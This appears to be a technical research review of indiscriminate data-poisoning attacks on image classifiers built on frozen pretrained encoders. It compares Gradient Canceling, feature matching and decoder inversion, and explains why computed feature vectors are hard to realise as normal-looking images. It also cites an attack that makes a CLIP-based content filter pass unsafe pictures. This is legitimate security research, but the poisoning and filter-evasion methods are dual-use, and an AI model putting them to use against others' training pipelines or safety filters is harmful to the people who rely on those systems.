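When poisoned images don't have to look normal, the model with the frozen encoder is the more vulnerable one. Unconstrained GC lowered the frozen ResNet-18's accuracy by 29.54 points at 0.03, more than twice the 13.73 points that Lu, Kamath and Yu report for a ResNet-18 with all layers training on the same dataset. The target heads differ, and overwriting the fully trained network with its target would have lowered accuracy by only 21.69 points, but the attack on the frozen encoder also came closer to its own target. Freezing an encoder therefore protects the head only to the extent that the poisoned images have to look realistic.

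GC poisons for the fully trained network remained recognisable without any explicit constraint, whereas those for the frozen encoder turned into noise. This probably helps explain why constraints matter less when all the layers train.

*SaTML Rebuttal* points out that targeted attacks show the opposite pattern. Feature collision mostly worked better against a frozen encoder than against a network trained end to end, although the later retests included one clear exception.

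A plausible explanation for the difference is that a targeted attack has to shift the decision boundary only enough to misclassify one picture, and a frozen encoder cannot learn to separate the poison from that picture. An indiscriminate attack has to make the head misclassify many pictures whose features remain as good as before. When all the layers are trained, poisons can degrade the features as well as the head. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

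### Unlearnable examples

Some attacks alter every training image slightly instead of adding a few strongly altered ones. The slightly altered images are called unlearnable examples, and researchers mostly propose them as protection. People could add faint noise to their photographs before posting them online, so that a company that collects them without permission gets a useless model.

Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise (EMN), an established method of this kind. It chooses a separate noise pattern δ for each image by solving

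min over ω, min over δ: l(f(μ + δ); ω)

Unusually for an attack, both steps lower the training loss. The noise makes each image very easy to classify, so the classifier relies on it and learns little about dogs or ships. It then fails on test images, which do not contain the noise. This optimisation problem is much easier to solve than the nested one because the attacker and the victim minimise the same quantity.

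The drops in test accuracy depend heavily on what the victim trains:

| What the victim trains | ResNet-18, same-data | ResNet-50, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| All layers, from the pretrained encoder | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Only the head, with the encoder frozen | 7.55 | 7.88 |

The first row comes from the original EMN experiments and involves no pretraining. Most of the protection disappears when the victim starts from a pretrained encoder, and freezing the encoder removes most of the rest. On clean data in the same-data setting, training all the layers gives higher accuracy, 95.22% against 89.71% with a frozen encoder. On the altered data, the frozen encoder does better, with 82.16% against 68.79%. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that adding a frozen encoder might be a natural defence against unlearnable examples.

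Later work offers a partial explanation. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the others on CIFAR-10 images with EMN noise. The network reached 64.93% accuracy on clean test images with the first two of its four blocks frozen, and 43.15% with the last two frozen. A network trained from random weights reached 18.47%. The early layers therefore seem to matter most.

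To a first approximation, noise δ changes the output of these early layers by their derivative times δ. Wang and colleagues found that the noise is relatively strong in fine detail, while pretrained early layers respond mainly to the broader structure of natural images. The change in output is therefore small. In the early blocks, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

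This cannot be a general property of frozen layers, because feature collision relies on a faint pixel pattern that a frozen encoder magnifies. An attacker who knows the weights can look for patterns that the early layers do respond to. When Wang and colleagues made the noise for the victim's exact pretrained weights, accuracy with the first two blocks frozen fell to 28.19%. The noise worked less well on networks with other pretrained weights, where accuracy was 45% or higher.

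The choice of attack also matters. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 84.10% with clean training data and 61.82% with EMN noise, a drop similar to the one in the table. Making the EMN noise with a pretrained network strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy to 59.84%.

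Their own attack, BAIT, lowered accuracy to 14.40%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. BAIT gives each class its own noise. It trains a pretrained network on altered images with their correct labels, then adjusts the noise so that, for example, adding the "ship" noise to a picture of a dog makes the network classify it as a ship. The noise is therefore optimized to override the picture's content, whereas EMN noise is not, because it always appears with the correct class.

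Li and colleagues trained every layer, so their result does not show how well BAIT would work against a frozen encoder. But it does make the 8-point drop a weak basis for treating frozen encoders as a defence, because that figure comes from an older method that also does poorly against pretrained networks when every layer is trained.

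## Turning poisoned features back into images

In the same-data setting, 1,500 freely chosen feature vectors lower accuracy by 36.61 points. When Gradient Canceling can only change the pixels of normal-looking images, the same number of poisons lowers it by 2.50 points. In a feature-targeted attack, the attacker tries to recover some of this difference by first computing harmful feature vectors and then looking for images whose features come close to them.

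### Splitting the problem

The direct attack looks for images ν in the permitted set Γ that minimise

½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(f(ν))‖²

where g is the average training gradient at the target head ω̂. The features f(ν) appear here only as an intermediate result on the way from pixels to gradient. Lu and colleagues turn them into a separate variable, ζ, and add a constraint that ties it to the images:

minimise ½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(ζ)‖² over ν in Γ and ζ, subject to ζ = f(ν)

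This is still the same problem, because the constraint leaves ζ no freedom of its own. The useful step comes next, when they replace both the constraint and the set Γ with penalties:

½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(ζ)‖² + (γ/2)‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖²

The features may now differ from ζ, with a penalty set by γ, and the images may differ from their base images μ′, with a penalty set by the closeness weight β. If γ is very large, any difference between the features and ζ is penalized so heavily that the solution is close to one that satisfies ζ = f(ν).

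The gradient term contains no images, so the attacker can minimise it without running the encoder. That gives an attack in three stages:

- Choose a head. GradPC changes the clean head to produce ω̂.
- Choose the features. Gradient Canceling adjusts ζ until the gradient term is small, ignoring the two penalties.
- Invert the features. With ζ fixed, the attacker looks for images that keep the two penalties small.

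Inversion has an advantage over the direct attack because its objective is a sum of squared distances, one for each image. The attacker can optimize each of the 1,500 poisons separately, toward its own target feature vector. In the direct attack, the best change to one image depends on what the other 1,499 contribute to the gradient.

The separation also loses information. The distance ‖f(ν) − ζ‖² weights errors in all 512 features equally, although some errors change the training gradient much more than others. Errors in different poisons also may not cancel. Each image starts as a clean picture and the penalty keeps it near that picture, so its features will probably fall short of ζ, on the side of normal features. If most poisons fall short in this way, their combined gradient will be too weak to hold the head at ω̂.

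### Decoder inversion

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of inverting the features. In decoder inversion, the attacker trains a second network, the decoder f⁻¹, to undo the frozen encoder f. The decoder trains on ordinary images and their feature vectors, learning to reconstruct each image μ so that f⁻¹(f(μ)) ≈ μ. The training loss combines the average absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixels with a measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. The trained decoder then turns each poisoned feature vector into an image in a single pass.

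A decoder that receives only the feature vector produces poor pictures. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 pretrained by MoCo, another contrastive method. With the encoder frozen, the reconstructions lacked the detailed structure of the originals. Training the encoder and decoder together improved the reconstructions, but they were still poor. Freezing the encoder therefore explains only part of the lost detail, and compressing 3,072 colour values into 512 numbers probably explains some of the rest.

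Older work found the same effect of freezing. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained decoders for a frozen AlexNet and compared them with autoencoders of the same design in which the AlexNet layers were also trained. The autoencoders had much lower reconstruction errors for the higher layers and could reconstruct a picture almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer.

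Contrastive training encourages the encoder to discard detail by rewarding similar feature vectors for copies of a picture with different crops and colours. Lu and colleagues suggest that such an encoder may be a poor basis for reconstruction. More recent results show that this depends on which of the encoder's outputs the decoder receives. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for several frozen encoders, including DINOv2, in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They measured how far the statistics of the reconstructed pictures differed from those of the originals, so a lower score is better. The DINOv2 version scored 0.49, compared with 0.62 for a widely used autoencoder trained specifically for reconstruction.

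Those decoders received far more input than a poisoner's decoder does. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the encoder supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each of 256 patches. The total is 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture has colour values. In Lu and colleagues' setup, the head receives one vector for the whole picture, so the attacker has only that vector to decode.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) compared pictures generated from a ResNet-50's features before and after averaging. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in a picture, then averages over the positions to get the single vector that its final layer classifies. Neukirch and colleagues used these features to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and passed 10,000 generated pictures back through the ResNet-50. The top prediction matched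 that of the original picture 63% of the time when the diffusion model had received the features at all 49 positions, and 22% of the time when it had received only their average.

The average fully determines the ResNet-50's prediction, so a generator that reproduced the average exactly would have matched the original prediction every time. The 22% therefore means that the generated pictures often had quite different features from the ones requested, even though every requested vector came from a real photograph. Neukirch and colleagues built their decoder for the full set of positions and copied the average into each one, so a decoder designed for averages might do better.

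A poisoner needs even more from the decoder, because ζ is not the feature vector of any real picture the decoder was trained on. Zheng and colleagues had a related problem, since their image generator produced feature vectors slightly unlike those of real pictures. They added noise to the features while training the decoder, so that it would learn to produce the same picture despite small deviations. This would probably not help a poisoner, who needs those deviations to show up in the picture.

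### Skip connections and the base image

Lu and colleagues restored the missing detail with a U-Net, a network whose skip connections pass the outputs of the encoder's earlier layers directly to the decoder. These layers still hold edges, colours and textures in their places, so the decoder reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures very well even though the encoder was frozen. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that combining the outputs of the last several layers improved reconstruction for newer encoders.

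The attacker has no early-layer outputs to go with ζ, because stage two computes only the final feature vector. The decoder takes them from the base image instead:

ν = f⁻¹(ζ, early-layer outputs for μ′)

Here μ′ is the clean picture whose feature vector was the starting point for ζ. If that picture shows a dog, the decoder receives a full description of the dog through the skip connections and the poisoned features through the final layer. During training, the skip connections alone were nearly enough to reconstruct the picture, so the decoder learned to rely little on the final feature vector. Changing that vector therefore has little effect on the output, and the poison looks like the original dog and has similar features.

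The squared distance between the features of these images and ζ is about 150, which is hard to judge because Lu and colleagues give no typical distance between the features of two clean images. They say that the skip connections largely dominate the poisoned images, making the constraint on the images too strong and hard to control. Decoder inversion has no setting like β that would let the attacker accept a noisier image to get a closer match. Removing the skip connections would make the output depend on ζ alone, but the images would lose their detail. Lu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for poisons made that way.

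The decoder also doesn't pass its picture back through the encoder to check the result. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out that when a decoder recovers text from sentence embeddings, the output depends on the decoder's design and training data as well as on the features. It also mentions text systems that do make such a check by computing the features of the text they generate, then revising it. Feature matching applies this kind of correction to images, without a decoder.

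### Feature matching

In feature matching, the attacker keeps ζ fixed and adjusts the pixels of each poison directly to reduce the two penalties. The method is feature collision with a computed vector in place of the features of a real photograph. The algorithm, which Lu and colleagues credit to Shafahi and colleagues, alternates the same two steps, moving the image towards the chosen features and then back towards the base image.

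Lu and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with γ = 1 and a step size η that started at 0.1 and gradually fell. At first, the second step of each round moves the picture about 2.4% of the way back to the base image with their default β of 0.25, and about 0.5% with β = 0.05.

As in feature collision, the picture stops changing when the two steps cancel, at which point

β(ν − μ′) = γ J_f(ν)ᵀ (ζ − f(ν))

where J_f(ν) holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The right side is zero if the features match ζ exactly, and then the left side requires the picture to be the unaltered base image. So if the base image doesn't already have the right features, feature matching always settles for an imperfect match. The step size does not appear in the condition, so lowering it during the run doesn't change where the balance lies.

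A simplified case shows what β does. Suppose the features have to move a distance d, and changing the picture by an amount u moves them by s·u. The best choice of u then closes a share s²/(s² + β) of the distance:

| Closeness weight β | Share closed if s = 0.5 | Share closed if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% |

Where the encoder responds strongly to pixel changes, even a strict β allows a fair match, and relaxing β helps less and less. Most of the distance remains at all three settings where the encoder barely responds. A real encoder has many directions of both kinds, and its response also varies with the image.

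The published algorithm also allows the attacker to go back and revise the features. After a round of work on the images, the attacker can lower the gradient term again and then move the feature vectors part of the way towards those that the images currently produce:

ζ_new = (ζ + ηγ f(ν)) / (1 + ηγ)

Repeating this would steer ζ away from vectors that are far from the features of any image. The same-data setting leaves plenty of room for such adjustments because it has far more adjustable numbers than equations. If one set of poisoned features cancels the gradient, a huge number of other sets normally do too, and some of them may be much easier to turn into images.

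Lu and colleagues mark the revision of ζ as optional, and in their experiments they went through the cycle only once, choosing the features and then the images. They therefore never adjusted the feature vectors to account for how well the images matched them. Repeated cycles might make the attack stronger, but they would be slow. One cycle with 1,500 poisons already takes three million passes through the encoder and back, and one with 50,000 poisons takes 100 million.

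### Picking a nearby base image

Stage two starts each poisoned vector at the features of a randomly chosen clean picture. The vector may end up far from those features, which makes that picture a poor starting point for the pixels. Lu and colleagues therefore give each vector z in ζ a new base image, the clean training picture x with the smallest ‖f(x) − z‖².

At a poisoning fraction of 0.03, this means comparing 1,500 vectors with 50,000 pictures, or 75 million distances. This takes little compute because the encoder has to process each training picture only once. Lu and colleagues report that the pairing makes feature matching converge much faster and reach a lower value of the objective, though they don't say by how much. As they describe the method, one picture could become the base image for several poisons.

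The pairing uses the attacker's knowledge of the victim's training data, but any large collection of similar pictures could probably supply base images. An attacker could also generate them. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) does this for targeted and backdoor attacks. It weakly steers a diffusion model with the attacker's objective, so that the generated pictures are already close to effective poisons but still match their labels. A standard poisoning attack then starts from those pictures, and a final step filters out ineffective poisons. The paper used a different objective, but for feature matching the attacker could steer the generator by the distance to ζ.

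### What happens to the labels

In stage two, a poisoned vector keeps the label of the picture it started from, and Gradient Canceling uses that label to choose the vector's position. After pairing the vector with a new base image, Lu and colleagues replace its label with that of the new image. The poison then looks correctly labelled, as a clean-label attack requires, but its effect on training may change.

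A poisoned feature vector might start from a dog image, keep the label "dog", and end up deep among the cat features. Training on it would push the head towards classifying cats as dogs. But the nearest training image is probably a cat, so feature matching starts from that image and labels the poison "cat". Even a perfect match would then pair cat-like features with the label "cat", which does little harm.

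A poison contributes (p_k − y_k)h to the gradient for class k, so changing its label from "dog" to "cat" adds the whole feature vector h to its contribution for "dog" and subtracts h from its contribution for "cat". The gradients then no longer balance as Gradient Canceling intended, however closely the image matches ζ.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often the label changes. If the nearest picture usually belongs to the original class, the effect is small. An attacker could avoid the problem by searching only among pictures with the original label, but the starting point would be more distant. Decoder inversion doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the original base image and its label.

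### Results in the same-data setting

In the table below, the last row gives the drop from the free feature vectors, which serves as a ceiling for the others. *SaTML Rebuttal* calls it an upper bound and says that an ideal feature-matching attack should equal it. The drops are in percentage points:

| Attack | Drop at 0.03 | Share of ceiling | Drop at 1 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 12% | 17.46 | 46% |
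| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 17% | 20.54 | 55% |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.47 | 34% | 24.57 | 65% |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 39% | 26.52 | 71% |
| Free feature vectors | 36.61 | 100% | 37.56 | 100% |

(For β = 0.1 at a fraction of 0.03, the paper prints a drop of 12.44 points, but its accuracies of 89.71% and 77.24% differ by 12.47.)

Splitting the problem helps. Feature matching with β = 0.25 keeps the pixels in the normal range, as the constrained direct attack does, but causes 2.5 times as much damage with 1,500 poisons. It beats the direct attack by 3.80 to 6.16 points at all four fractions Lu and colleagues tested. Even decoder inversion does better than the direct attack, although its images barely express the poisoned features.

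Still, more than four fifths of the potential damage is lost at a fraction of 0.03. Adding a few thousand poisons changes little, since 5,000 poisons with β = 0.25 lower accuracy by 7.38 points. Much more of the potential damage survives at a fraction of 1, where each poison has to contribute less.

The size of the poisoned feature vectors might explain some of this pattern, but two versions of the paper give different sizes. At a fraction of 0.03, the preprint puts the vectors 4% above normal, whereas Lu and colleagues describe them as "4× larger" in the conference proceedings. If the second figure is right, it would help explain why normal-looking images cannot reproduce them. At a fraction of 1, however, both versions put the vectors within the normal range, and feature matching with β = 0.25 still reaches only 55% of the ceiling, so excessive size cannot be the only obstacle.

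The changed labels may account for part of the gap between feature matching and the ceiling, because the free feature vectors kept their original labels. Decoder inversion fell even further short with its labels unchanged, so the images themselves are the likely cause there. Comparing the remaining feature distances would help separate the two effects, but Lu and colleagues report a distance of 150 for decoder inversion and none for feature matching.

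### Trading realism for damage

A smaller β gives a stronger attack and a worse-looking picture. The next table adds the two versions of the direct attack, to show the whole range at a fraction of 0.03 in the same-data setting:

| Attack | Largest pixel values | Appearance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling on pixels, with constraints | Normal range | Imperceptible noise | 2.50 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | Normal range | Imperceptible noise | 6.30 |
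| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | About 3 times normal | Visible noise | 12.47 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | About 5.5 times normal | More visible noise | 14.37 |
| Gradient Canceling on pixels, no constraints | About 100 times normal | No trace of the original | 29.54 |

Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 doubles the damage. Lowering it again to 0.05 adds less than two points, while the largest pixel values almost double. The simplified case shows the same diminishing returns, although its percentages measure how closely the features match and don't directly measure accuracy.

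Lu and colleagues judged the noise themselves, and they say people can easily tell the images made with β = 0.1 and 0.05 from clean ones. A noisy picture of a dog may still be correctly labelled "dog", so these poisons can be clean-label in the strict sense, but anyone who looked through the training set would notice them.

Like the unconstrained poisons from the direct attack, these images have pixel values outside the range an ordinary image file can store. Saving one would cut off the extreme values and change the features. Feature matching doesn't clip pixel values. Adding a clipping step would show how much of the extra damage survives in a valid image file, but Lu and colleagues don't report that test. For someone who can only submit pictures, the relevant result is 6.30 points.

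### Results in the transfer setting

With the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, feature matching comes much closer to the ceiling:

| Attack | Drop at 0.03 | Share of ceiling | Drop at 1 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder inversion | 5.11 | 12% | 18.97 | 44% |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 21.53 | 50% | 42.34 | 98% |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 33.45 | 78% | 43.40 | 101% |
| Free feature vectors | 43.02 | 100% | 43.02 | 100% |

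Lu and colleagues left out β = 0.05 because it was not much better than 0.1. The 43.40-point drop is slightly above the ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling was measured with one particular set of feature vectors and isn't a proven limit for other poisons.

Decoder inversion achieves almost the same share of the ceiling as in the same-data setting, so the transfer setting does not make every kind of inversion easier. Only feature matching improves greatly, and much of its improvement comes from images with pixel values outside the normal range. With β = 0.25 and 1,500 poisons, 181 images have such values, and these images are also noisier. With β = 0.1, 274 images do, and their values are much more extreme. The drop is far smaller once the victim removes the out-of-range images.

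In the same-data setting, by contrast, pixel values stay roughly within the normal range when β is 0.25. The same β may not be equally strict in both settings, because the feature distance sums errors over 2,048 features for the ResNet-50 and 512 for the ResNet-18, and the two encoders take images of different sizes. The balance between the two penalties also depends on how strongly each encoder responds to pixel changes. The 21.53 points therefore can't be compared directly with the 6.30 points as damage done by equally realistic images.

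## Why a chosen feature vector may have no realistic input

Tiny changes to a picture can move its feature vector a long way. But Lu and colleagues found that producing a modest change in the vector often takes more than a tiny change to the picture, even when the poisoned vector is of ordinary size. They describe the result as possibly counterintuitive and leave the explanation to future work.

The two observations are compatible because an attacker who only wants to move the features far can use whichever direction in feature space responds most strongly to the pixels. Reaching a chosen vector requires changing every feature by a specified amount, including combinations of features that hardly respond. Lu and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of neural networks to a large Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of feature change to pixel change. A large constant guarantees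 that some pixel changes have a big effect on the features, but many feature changes may still be very hard to produce.

### A linear model of inversion

A linear approximation shows how large the difference can be. It is only an illustration, because Lu and colleagues did not measure these quantities for their encoders. Let x be the base picture, δ the change to its pixels, and r = ζ − f(x) the shift the attacker wants in its features. For small changes,

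f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Feature matching then amounts to minimising

(γ/2)‖Jδ − r‖² + (β/2)‖δ‖²

The singular value decomposition splits J into separate channels, each pairing one pattern of pixel changes with one direction in feature space. Adding one unit of the pattern moves the features σ units in that direction, where σ is the channel's singular value. The ResNet-18 has 512 features, so it has at most 512 channels.

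The pixel patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the feature directions, so each channel behaves like the simplified case that showed the effect of β. For a desired shift r_i, the best pixel change is a = γσr_i/(γσ² + β), which moves the features by σa. The attacker therefore achieves this share of the desired shift:

γσ²/(γσ² + β)

With Lu and colleagues' default settings, γ = 1 and β = 0.25, a desired shift of one unit gives these values:

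| Singular value σ | Share of the shift achieved | Pixel change at the best compromise | Pixel change for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.38 | 10 |

In the weakest channel, an exact match is so expensive that the best compromise is to leave the features almost where they were.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift each of these three channels by one unit, a distance of about 1.7 in feature space. An exact match requires a pixel change of length 10.2, nearly all of it for the weakest channel. A pixel change of the same length aimed only at the strongest channel would move the features by more than 20 units. An encoder can therefore be very sensitive to some small pixel changes and still require a large one to produce a short, specified shift.

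The problem gets worse as the desired shift spreads over more channels. If it is spread evenly over all 512, the 20 strongest channels account for only 4% of its squared length, so an attacker who matched those 20 perfectly and left the others unchanged would still have 96% of the squared distance remaining.

A channel with a singular value of zero does not respond to small pixel changes. This happens, for example, when a feature is an average of the outputs of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, and all of them output zero because their inputs are negative. The feature's gradient is then zero too, so feature matching cannot use it to find pixel changes that would switch the feature on.

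### Singular values of real encoders

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, describe this difficulty as the counterpart of adversarial examples. If large changes to a picture barely move the features, a small requested change in the features can require a large change to the picture. They computed all the singular values for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and took the median over 50 test pictures. Over the first five layers, the largest singular value grew with depth while the small ones shrank considerably. Depth can therefore make the features more sensitive to some small changes in the picture while making other changes in the features harder to produce. Their network had no pooling, batch normalisation or residual connections, so the pattern in a ResNet may differ.

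Larger encoders also respond unevenly, though how unevenly depends on the pretraining. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, estimated singular values for 26 pretrained encoders on ImageNet pictures. They summarised each set with the score

(Σσ)² / Σσ²

which equals 1 if a single channel does all the work and 32 if all 32 estimated channels are equally strong. A ResNet-50 pretrained with Barlow Twins, a method that discourages features from duplicating one another, scored 28.8. A vision transformer pretrained with MoCo v3, the combination that Lu and colleagues also attacked, scored 16.3. Pretraining lowered the score of every encoder when Chung and Kim compared it with an untrained network of the same design on noise images.

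These scores probably understate the unevenness. Chung and Kim estimated them from 32 random pixel patterns, which cannot reveal the weakest of an encoder's hundreds of channels. The weakest channels matter most for an exact match.

They also give a formula that suggests why free feature vectors might depend on weak channels. If small random pixel changes have covariance Σ_δ, the features have covariance of about JΣ_δJᵀ. When the pixel changes are equally large in every direction, the variance of the features along a channel is proportional to σ². Small pixel changes therefore move the features little in directions that are hard to reach. Gradient Canceling can place poisons in directions where clean features hardly vary, and its objective does not favour directions that pictures can reach.

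It is unknown whether Lu and colleagues' poisons depend on weak channels. Checking would take fairly little compute, since 512 backward passes through the ResNet-18 give the full Jacobian for one picture. One could then split ζ − f(x) into its channels and see how much of it falls in the weak ones.

### Targets taken from real pictures

A target can be reachable even when every feature is specified. Sabour and colleagues tried to give one picture the features of another in more than 20,000 pairs. Even when each colour value could change by at most 5 out of 255, the optimisation closed at least a fifth of the distance between the two pictures' features in 99.9% of pairs. With a limit of 10, the altered picture was often closer to the target in feature space than any other picture was.

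Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, did the same with ImageBind, whose image encoder turns a picture of 150,528 colour values into 1,024 features. Plain gradient descent brought a picture's features very close to another picture's without noticeably changing how it looked. This took about 3,000 steps with a large step size and 25,000 with a small one. The method also worked when the starting picture was random noise.

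The measurements fit the linear model reasonably well. A few channels dominated the Jacobian, and the features moved roughly in a straight line as the picture changed. The pixel changes chosen by gradient descent were about 100 times as effective as random ones. A factor of about 12 would appear even if all 1,024 channels were equally strong, because most of a random pixel pattern has no effect on the features. But the Jacobian's singular values changed noticeably between the start and end of the process, so a calculation at the base picture cannot fully predict the result.

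These successes differ from Lu and colleagues' task in at least two ways. Every target was the feature vector of a real picture, whereas ζ comes from an optimisation that does not use pictures. The pictures were also much larger, with 147 colour values for each ImageBind feature, compared with six for each ResNet-18 feature.

A control experiment could help separate the two explanations. The attacker would run feature matching on CIFAR-10 with the same β, but target the features of real pictures that are as far from the base images' features as ζ is. If those targets were much easier to match, the choice of ζ would be the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues do not report such a test. Feature collision works poorly on CIFAR-10 under a strict pixel limit, which suggests that small pictures are at least part of the problem.

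### Vectors outside the encoder's range

Some feature vectors do not correspond to any input at all. An encoder's range is the set of vectors it can output, and an attacker who chooses ζ freely can easily end up with a vector outside it.

A standard ResNet computes its features by averaging ReLU outputs over the positions in a picture. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the features can't be negative either. If ζ has a value of −0.3 in one feature, the closest value a picture can produce is zero. If ζ has −0.3 in 100 features, the squared distance between f(ν) and ζ is at least 100 × 0.09 = 9 for any picture ν.

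Vision transformers have a different restriction. They usually end with layer normalisation, which gives every vector the same mean and spread and then applies fixed multipliers and offsets. The resulting features can be negative, but they all lie on a curved surface, and a freely chosen vector will almost never lie exactly on it.

An inversion algorithm may return an input even when no input can produce the target vector. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines feature inversion as finding the inputs whose features are closest to a target vector. The closest input can still be a poor match, so one has to check the remaining distance between its features and the target as well as the picture.

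Feature collision and the polytope attacks mostly avoid this problem because their target vectors come from real photographs. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), an early method for changing a picture's internal features, accepts any vector as a target. Lu and colleagues' method does not constrain the poisoned vectors ζ in either the Gradient Canceling objective or the published feature-matching algorithm. These vectors start as the features of clean pictures, so a ResNet's have no negative entries at first, but the gradient steps can make entries negative. Lu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned features end up negative.

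The attacker could set negative entries to zero after each step. Since many different sets of vectors can cancel the same gradient, this might reduce the damage only slightly. But ζ could still fall outside the encoder's range, because features also depend on one another. Suppose one feature is ReLU(u) and another is ReLU(u − 1), where u measures how strongly a picture contains some texture. The second feature can never exceed the first, so no picture has the values 0.2 and 3, although both are positive.

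Very harmful feature vectors can have inputs, but the inputs found by Gradient Canceling on unconstrained pixels were noise. These poisons did most of the damage that freely chosen feature vectors do, and because they passed through the encoder, their features were within the encoder's range. That range alone therefore cannot explain why normal-looking poisons are weak. The features of pictures that still look like their base images form a much smaller set than the encoder's full range.

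### What image reconstruction tells a poisoner

Researchers have long reconstructed pictures from feature vectors, mainly to find out what a network retains. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) discusses a conflict much like the one Lu and colleagues noticed. Others had reconstructed pictures well from the early layers of networks and from hand-designed features such as SIFT, yet adding faint noise could give any two pictures nearly identical SIFT features. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that both results can hold because such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural pictures, so a search that strongly prefers natural pictures would not find it.

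A natural picture and a quite different picture with faint noise added can share a feature vector. Sabour and colleagues showed this by applying Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method to their altered pictures. The reconstructions from higher layers resembled the picture whose features the researchers had copied, although the altered picture looked like the original.

This makes reconstruction quality a poor measure of how easy poisoning is. Reconstruction works best when the features determine the picture uniquely, whereas a poisoner benefits when many pictures share the same features, because one of them may look like a correctly labelled base image. In an extreme example, Behrmann and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" until it looked like a "6" or a "4" while all 100 outputs of the network's first layer stayed exactly the same.

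Adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small harmful changes to its input, makes it easier to reconstruct inputs from their features. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found that the features of networks trained this way are approximately invertible. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) found that this holds even for images unlike the training data.

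A robust encoder would probably still make the poisoner's task harder. If faint patterns have little effect, a picture of a dog has to look more like a cat before it gets a cat's features. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested something similar on a content filter that classifies each picture by its nearest neighbour in feature space. The attack moved the features of unsafe pictures towards those of 16 safe ones, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the filter then classified 89.0% of the unsafe pictures as safe, up from 0.2% before the attack. With a robust version of the same encoder, it classified 18.6% as safe. Matching an exact vector would be even harder, because this attack only had to bring the features nearer to some safe picture than to any picture of another kind.

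Recent decoders for frozen encoders can produce detailed reconstructions, but they generally receive more information than the linear head does. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains its decoder on a grid of vectors, one per image patch, as Zheng and colleagues' decoders do. *VFMF* (2025) describes many "high-bandwidth" visual features as approximately invertible and trains a network to turn them back into pictures. These features are also used to predict depth and outline objects, so they must record where things are. The single pooled vector a poisoner has to match leaves out most of that information.

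*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes a newer generator that works back through a frozen encoder in stages. Each stage learns to reverse one segment of the encoder, using features of the same picture at successive levels. The paper notes that deeper layers retain a picture's meaning but lose its appearance and spatial detail, so the generator has to fill these in. A poisoner might use this freedom to fill in details from a base image. But like the earlier decoders, the generator learns only from the features of real pictures.

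Pooling also has an advantage for the poisoner. With a ResNet-50, only the average of the 49 vectors has to equal ζ, so the attacker can choose 100,352 numbers to meet 2,048 conditions. But again, no picture could produce most of the grids that meet these conditions, so the extra freedom helps only if the attacker can search among real pictures. Neukirch and colleagues' weak results with averaged features suggest that current decoders do not use this freedom well.

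### Text and software

Lu and colleagues left text out of their experiments because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, they explain that the usual ways to alter text, such as deleting, reordering or substituting words, are heuristic, and that it isn't clear how to design an algorithm that finds the best change.

A frozen text encoder produces only a finite set of feature vectors from texts up to a given length, so a freely chosen ζ will almost certainly match none of them. The gradient may indicate how a word's internal vector should change, but there may be no word with the resulting vector. The edited text must also still fit its label. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes only one word but makes a "negative" label wrong.

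Even when a suitable text exists, a search may fail to find it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tried to recover sentences from the output of CLIP's text encoder, so every target vector had a text that produced it exactly. For one model size, the search recovered 34.4% of the words with an ordinary encoder and 46.4% with a robust one. These figures show how difficult the search is, but they do not measure how well an attack would work, because a poisoner does not need to recover the original words.

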